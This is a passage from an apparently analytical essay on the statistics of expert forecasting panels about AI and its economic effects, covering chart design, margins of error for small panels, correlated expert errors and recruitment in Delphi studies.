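The method would give the opposite result for people who expect AI to transform the economy. In the paper's invented example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Their disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 11% of the variance, and their disagreement about its effects accounts for 3%. The finding therefore describes people who mostly expect modest effects, and it can't show what they and the heads of AI companies disagree about.

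Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios combine several abilities, from research to household robotics. Two economists might picture different machines when they imagine "rapid progress", and the calculation would count the resulting difference as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think this effect was small because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

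The problem is probably worse for 2050. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two economists can agree on the scenario and still expect AI to develop very differently over the following 20 years. That difference would also count as disagreement about AI's effects, and may partly explain why the figure for labour force participation is so high.

The researchers removed some forecasts because they implied a negative variance, which is impossible. They had collected ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, and used these to calculate the forecasts for slow or moderate progress. If someone gives a narrow range overall but a wide one for a scenario they consider likely, the calculated variance for the other scenarios can be negative. In the text, the researchers report removing 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, but in an appendix they report about 6% to 16%. For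 the public, the share reached 42% on one question. Some of these cases may be due to contradictory beliefs and others to badly fitting curves.

Each economist's own uncertainty made up most of the variance, compared with about half in LEAP. Much of the difference may be because economists have long records of growth rates to start from, which the survey displayed, while the share of work that AI assists has little history. Disagreement was larger where the future might differ more from the past. Disagreement accounted for 62% of the variance in forecasts of labour force participation in 2050 among people from AI companies and AI policy.

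### What charts show and hide

RAND's forecasters charted each development as a bar from the lower quartile to the upper, with the median marked. Dozens of these bars fit on one page for comparison. But a panel whose answers are spread evenly from 2030 to 2050 gets the same bar, from 2035 to 2045 with a median of 2040, as a panel where half answer 2035 and half answer 2045. The bar also leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, so it would not show the panellist who expects Rome's taxis to take until 2070. A dot for each person would show both the split and the outliers, and a chart has plenty of room for the dots when the panel has 20 or fewer people.

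An agree/disagree grid, like the one for the twelve futurists, has a cell for each person's view of each statement. It shows whether the same people dissent each time or different people do, which a list of percentages can't show. Like a tally, the grid doesn't show how confident anyone is, but it can separate "unsure" from "no opinion" if the researchers use two shades instead of leaving both blank.

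Forecasts for several years often appear as a line with shaded bands around it. Many of these bands show how much the experts' central forecasts differ, though readers tend to take them for the range in which the outcome will probably fall. Murphy and colleagues, for example, chart the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' central forecasts and state that these are not confidence intervals. Eighty per cent of the central forecasts lie between the outer lines, but this doesn't mean that the outcome has an 80% chance of landing there. If every expert gave the same central forecast, the bands would shrink to a single line, however unsure the experts were.

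In Karger and colleagues' charts, the shading runs from the median of the experts' 10th-percentile forecasts to the median of their 90th-percentile forecasts. It shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree. Charts that shade the disagreement look almost the same, so readers have to check the caption. LEAP's forecast for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 has a median of 18% and at least three ranges that a chart could show.

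| Range | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| 9% to 30% | The middle half of the experts' central forecasts |
| 9% to 28% | The medians of the experts' 25% and 75% points |
| 7.3% to 34.6% | The middle half of the combined forecast |

The similarity of these ranges is a coincidence. If experts agreed closely on a question but were all very unsure, their central forecasts would cover a narrow range and the other two ranges would be wide.

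Charts of the combined forecast show a smooth curve that is higher where outcomes are more likely. The area under such a curve should be 1, so a wide curve has to be low. Murphy and colleagues instead scale their curves to the same height to make the shapes easier to compare. The standard deviation for assisted work hours is nearly four times as large in 2030 as in 2025, so if the two curves had the same shape, the one for 2030 would have almost four times the area, and a reader might think it contained more probability. The smoothness can also mislead, because the curve looks equally precise where experts gave answers and where the fitted distribution filled in the rest.

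Before-and-after plots are the most useful charts for a study with several rounds. They draw a line for each panellist from the first answer to the last. For the panel on Rome's taxis, the plot would show the three earliest answers moving later, two late ones moving earlier, and two staying the same. Two quartile bars side by side would show only that the range had narrowed.

With hundreds of panellists, the lines overlap too much to follow, and a scatter plot works better. It shows each person's first answer on the horizontal axis and their last on the vertical axis, so the points for people who did not change their answer lie on the diagonal. Neither chart can include people who answered only once, unless the researchers mark them separately.

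## What a small panel can and cannot show

A chart can show every answer a small panel gave, but not how the results would have differed with different panelists. For the tallies in the twelve-person study of computing in 2040, a reader can estimate how much they would have varied by treating the panel as a random sample of a large population of futurists. This estimate is a useful starting point, although the real panel was nothing like a random sample.

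### The margin of error in a dozen answers

All twelve futurists agreed that competition will have led developers to cut corners on AI safety. If 90% of all futurists held that view, twelve picked at random would all agree 28% of the time (0.9¹² = 0.28). If just under 74% held it, all twelve would agree only 2.5% of the time. The exact 95% interval for 12 out of 12 runs from 74% to 100%. It excludes any level of support that would produce a tally at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time.

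These are the intervals for the five forecasts that Weir and colleagues published. The last column allows for panellists who were unsure or had no opinion. Its lower figure applies if all of them would have disagreed when pressed, and its upper figure applies if all would have agreed.

| Forecast | Agreed, of those with an opinion | 95% interval | Interval allowing for missing opinions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
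| Developers will have cut corners on AI safety | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 74% to 100% |
| People will trade ownership tokens | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 52% to 100% |
| Truth will be harder to tell from fiction | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | 35% to 98% |
| Accidents will be harder to tell from attacks | 5 of 7 | 29% to 96% | 15% to 98% |
| Quantum computing will only be starting to matter | 3 of 7 | 10% to 82% | 5% to 90% |

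For each of the last three forecasts, the interval includes 50%, so the tallies don't show whether most futurists agree. The intervals estimate how many futurists would agree, not how likely the forecasts are to come true.

A panel's median date also has a margin of error. In the invented panel on Rome's driverless taxis, seven people gave first-round answers from 2031 to 2070, with a median of 2036. If the seven were a random sample of experts, each answer would be equally likely to fall above or below the median for all such experts. The chance that all seven fell on the same side would be 2 × 0.5⁷, or 1.6%, so the full 39-year range would contain that wider median about 98% of the time. Leaving out the lowest and highest answers narrows the range to 2033 to 2045, but lowers the confidence to 87.5%. With twelve panellists, the range from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest would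 contain the wider median about 96% of the time.

The uncertainty about the futurists' tallies is larger than the intervals suggest. One reason is that the panel considered 36 statements, which made it more likely that at least one would produce a striking result by chance. If 70% of futurists accepted each statement, a random panel of twelve would unanimously accept any given one only 1.4% of the time. Over 36 statements, however, that averages one unanimous result every two studies. The interval for such a result would start at 74%, above the true figure of 70%.

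Recruitment is a bigger problem. The panel grew out of the lead author's contacts, and people who know one another often read the same things and work on similar projects. If half of all futurists accept a forecast but 90% of the people in one professional network do, twelve people from that network will all accept it 28% of the time. When they do, the interval will again start at 74%, far above the true 50%. Twelve people picked at random from all futurists would all accept it in only about one panel in 4,000.

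Researchers can correct for this statistically only if they know how the network differs from everyone else. LEAP could reweight its panel because it had a list of the people invited and hundreds of answers. On a panel of twelve, an under-represented group may have one member or none.

### Why three hundred people may add little

Recruiting more people reduces the error that comes from the luck of the draw, but panellists can also make the same mistakes. Suppose each panellist's error has a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error of n panellists is then

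s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

This comes from adding n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by n². As the panel grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same because it represents the mistakes that panellists share.

Suppose each panellist's error has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the correlation between any two panellists' errors is 0.3. The standard deviation of the average error is then 6.0 years for 12 panellists and 5.5 years for 300. If the errors were independent, it would be 2.9 years for 12 and 0.6 years for 300.

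A panel of n forecasters is as precise as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters, a number that never exceeds 1/r, however large the panel. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how groups solve difficult problems reliably, derives this formula for committees that vote.

| Panellists | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.3 | Worth, if r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
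| 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the correlation is only 0.1, expanding the panel from 12 to 60 people is still worth the effort because it adds the equivalent of three independent forecasters. At 0.3, it adds the equivalent of less than half a forecaster. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that these limits tend to be remarkably low.

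Yes-or-no questions have a similar limit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a whole field has misjudged something important. Each expert has a 40% chance of answering correctly if it has, and a 70% chance if it hasn't. A single expert is then right 64% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel 80% of the time. Adding more experts to that very large panel can't raise its accuracy, because when the field is mistaken, a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely.

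Nobody has measured r for forecasts about 2040, which would take many resolved questions, but there is evidence from other subjects. In *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, Kevin Wilson (2017) analysed all the studies in a database kept at TU Delft. He found that correlations between different experts were more common than correlations among one expert's own answers. In studies where experts' judgements were correlated, methods that allowed for this produced better forecasts than methods that didn't.

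In *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, Wilson and Farrow (2018) name shared biases, backgrounds and experience as possible causes of correlation between experts' judgements. Researchers can also cause it, as the LEAP researchers did with the starting figure for AI use at work.

Real panels also do less well than the phrase "wisdom of crowds" suggests. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) used a long-running survey in which professional forecasters predict US economic figures for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The group's combined forecast beat every individual in less than 2% of cases and most individuals in less than 70%. In simulated groups of unbiased forecasters, the combined forecast beat most individuals almost every time. Shared biases, which averaging can't remove, probably explain much of the difference.

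This is not a good reason to rely on one expert instead. Suppose an event happens in 2040 and three experts had forecast 2041, 2042 and 2060. Their mean, about 2048, is further from 2040 than two of the three forecasts. But someone who picks one expert at random has a one-in-three chance of being 20 years off. The average squared error of such a pick is 135, compared with 59 for the mean. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) also measure accuracy by squared error. They conclude that a weighted average is almost always a better choice than the group's best member, unless it is certain beforehand who the best member is.

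### What a variety of backgrounds changes

The correlation between panellists' errors depends partly on whom researchers invite. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) explains agreement between judges through the cues they use. People who rely on the same cues may therefore make the same mistake even if they have never met.

Suppose a researcher recruits two groups of six people. Errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between the groups, perhaps because one group studies chips and the other studies hospital management. These twelve people are worth 4.8 independent forecasters, which is more than 300 people from one group would be worth. Twelve people in four such groups of three would be worth 7.5. Errors in real groups will rarely be uncorrelated between groups, so these figures are likely upper limits on what variety can achieve.

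Variety can even justify adding a less accurate forecaster. Take twelve similar people whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 years and a correlation of 0.3. A thirteenth person of the same kind reduces the standard deviation of the average error from 5.99 years to 5.95. An outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs, but half as large again, reduces it to 5.64. The outsider would remain the better choice until their errors were almost three times as large as the others'. (This assumes that the outsider's forecasts are not systematically too early or too late.)

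Davis-Stober and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that the best person to add is the one who differs most from the rest, ideally someone who tends to be too early when the others are too late. They cite research in which forecasts became more positively correlated once people could see one another's, which is another reason to keep the first-round answers.

Job titles are an imperfect guide to this kind of variety. The twelve futurists worked on subjects from smart grids to retail, but they all answered during the same wave of media interest in generative AI. A researcher could check for overlap by asking each panellist which evidence influenced them most. If ten of the twelve name the same two reports, the panel is probably less varied than its job titles suggest.

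Asking the same people in several ways helps less than adding experts. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared the two approaches on a different task, judging how strongly quantities were correlated. Both improved accuracy, but adding experts generally improved it much more.

### Where the advice on panel size comes from

Much of the recent advice on panel size comes from health research. *From Opinions to Outcomes*, a 2026 article on research methods in critical care, suggests 10 to 15 panellists if their backgrounds are similar and up to 20 if they differ. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, also from 2026, recommends 10 to 30 for similar panellists and 30 or more, sometimes 60 to 90, for mixed panels. These numbers are meant to give each group enough members and leave enough people for the last round, and do not come from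 a calculation of error.

*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* recommends a panel of 8 to 23 people. The figure of 23 comes from *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (2005), in which Akins, Tolson and Cole wanted at least 15 answers about patient safety. They expected about 70% of people to respond, so they recruited 23, and all of them answered. They then used a computer to draw 1,000 and then 2,000 random samples from those answers. The average ratings hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that a small panel of similarly trained experts gives stable results.

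Samples drawn from the same 23 answers are bound to have nearly the same average. On one item, the panel's mean rating was 3.64 out of 4, with a 95% interval from 3.39 to 3.88. After 1,000 samples were drawn from the panel's answers, the interval was 3.63 to 3.65. The narrower interval shows only how precisely the computer measured the mean of those 23 answers, and doesn't account for experts outside the panel who might have answered differently.

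A better test is to start with a large panel and draw smaller ones from it. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, did this with 91 experts who had scored 205 ideas for research on newborn health. Random samples of 15 people typically picked 12 of the full panel's top 20 ideas, compared with about two expected by chance. Samples of 55 picked 15, and samples of 90 picked 16.

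In *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) used three health studies with 175, 333 and 553 usable participants. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size tested and counted how many questions had the same median rating as in the full panel.

| People in the sample | Medians reproduced, average | Range across the three studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
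| 20 | 67% | 61% to 73% |
| 40 | 76% | 71% to 81% |
| 60 | 81% | 77% to 84% |
| 80 | 84% | 81% to 86% |
| 200 | 90% | 88% to 91% |

A panel of twelve is smaller than any tested and would presumably reproduce the median less than 67% of the time. However, a median counted as reproduced only if it matched exactly on a nine- or ten-point scale, so many of the failures may have been small.

Panel size hardly affected the average share of questions that reached consensus, which was 69% with 20 people and 68% with 500. But the middle half of the results spanned 15 percentage points with 20 people and only 5 with 500. A small panel may therefore report about the right amount of agreement while agreeing on the wrong questions.

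A panel's composition can matter more than its size. When Yoshida and colleagues divided their panel into people from high-income countries and those from poorer ones, the two groups shared only eight of their top 20 ideas. The median score for an idea's potential impact, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 32 in the high-income group and 54 in the other. A panel of 500 people from rich countries would have given a very precise estimate of that group's opinion but would not have shown these differences.

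All these studies measure how well a small panel reproduces a large one, not how well either predicts events. If 300 experts are wrong about 2040, a panel of twelve that matches them perfectly will be wrong too.

### Invitations, refusals and dropout

*Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, published in 2020 by Ross Gruetzemacher and four colleagues, is a Delphi study on how to forecast AI. It is separate from the similarly titled 2022 paper on a survey of machine learning researchers. The team asked experts what AI forecasting researchers should study and which methods they should use, then had the experts rate each suggestion from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

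The team could identify only 32 suitable experts. Fifteen took part, nine of them only after a reminder, and twelve completed the second round. All 17 people who did not respond had published on the subject. Five participants had not published on it, though they were helping to develop forecasting platforms. If publishing had nothing to do with accepting, the chance that all five unpublished experts would accept was only about 1.5%. The researchers think self-selection probably affected the results, although they also consider the participants generally representative of the people they invited.

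Many participants also skipped individual questions, which the team allowed so that people wouldn't drop out. The team tried to correct for the missing ratings but judged the attempts insufficient, so it made few firm recommendations. Even with twelve full sets of answers, one person changing a rating by one point would move the average by 0.08. Two of the questions about what to forecast had average importance scores of 4.00 and 4.11, so one or two people could have reversed their order.

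Dropout makes small panels harder to run. Manyara and colleagues report that recent Delphi studies for medical reporting guidelines lost between 11% and 33% of their participants. A researcher who wants 12 complete sets of answers and expects to lose a third of the panel has to start with 18 people. At the acceptance rate of the 2020 study, recruiting 18 people would take about 38 invitations, more than the number of experts Gruetzemacher's team could find. The team also advised inexperienced researchers not to approach AI experts at all, because it feared tiring out such a small group.

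Sampling error is lower when a panel includes a large share of its field, as even 12 people can in a small field. If a researcher picked 12 people at random from a field of 32, sampling error would be about 20% smaller than for 12 people picked from a very large field. But this helps only if the 32 are all the experts, which depends on who counts as an expert.

Health researchers can choose panelists by criteria such as years of practice or publications. Akins and colleagues required knowledge of a particular framework for managing quality in hospitals, and only about 100 Americans qualified. But nobody has years of practice with a technology that does not exist yet. For a question about AI tutors in 2040, an AI researcher, a head teacher and a superforecaster each have only part of the relevant knowledge. A panel of AI researchers might know when the software will be good enough but not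 how schools buy it.

Dividing the question is probably better than looking for people who can answer all of it. AI researchers could forecast when software will be able to teach a full mathematics course, and head teachers and education officials could forecast how long schools would then take to adopt it. But Manyara and colleagues suggest 20 to 30 people per group, so a panel of twelve can't reliably show how two professions differ.

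### What a dozen people are good for

Small panels are much better at finding possibilities than at measuring how common opinions are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend their study on these grounds, arguing that self-selection matters less when the aim is to explore. This is a good defence of their list of research questions. One of them, how to check long-term forecasts against history or near-term progress, is worth asking no matter who proposed it. The defence is weaker for the importance ratings, because they depend on who gave them.

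A dozen interviews will turn up most of the common ideas. If one expert in five would raise a point without prompting, the chance that at least one of twelve randomly chosen experts will raise it is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. The chance falls to 72% if one expert in ten would raise it, and to 46% if one in twenty would. Yoshida and colleagues note that researchers who study interviews often find that about 15 interviews are enough to reach most of the ideas in a group. Neither result applies to ideas that are common elsewhere but absent from the network the panel was recruited from.

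The value of a reason also doesn't depend on how many panellists gave it. One futurist compared quantum computing to the transputer, a 1980s chip designed for many processors to work together, and argued that ordinary computers had overtaken such designs by the time they were ready for the market. Anyone can test that argument by comparing the progress of quantum machines with that of ordinary ones.

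Interviews also give experts time to explain their answers, which is hard to offer to hundreds of people. Written comments can't always replace interviews. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues opened a shared document for anonymous discussion between rounds, they received only two minor comments.

Researchers and journalists can report a lot from a twelve-person study if they word their claims carefully. These examples use the study of computing in 2040.

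| The study supports | The study does not support | What the stronger sentence would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All twelve panellists expected competition to lead developers to cut corners on AI safety. | At least 74% of futurists expect this. | A random sample of futurists |
| Eight panellists expected truth to be harder to recognise, two did not, and two were unsure or had no opinion. | Most experts expect truth to be harder to recognise. | A random sample of a defined group of experts, with a clear majority |
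| Two panellists thought it reasonable to expect an AI incident with a million deaths by 2040. | Experts expect such an incident. | The same question put to a random sample of experts |
| Three of the seven panellists with an opinion thought quantum computing would only be starting to matter. | There is a 43% chance that quantum computing will only be starting to matter. | A probability from each panellist, and evidence that such forecasts are accurate |
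| More panellists agreed with the forecast about truth than with the one about attacks. | Experts are more confident about the forecast on truth. | Probabilities for both forecasts from a random sample of experts |

The sample for the second row could be small. If 12 out of 15 randomly chosen experts agreed, the interval would run from 52% to 96%, enough to show a majority. Showing that support for two forecasts really differs would be harder. Telling 80% agreement from 71% with reasonable reliability would take nearly 400 randomly chosen people for each forecast, if different people judged each one.
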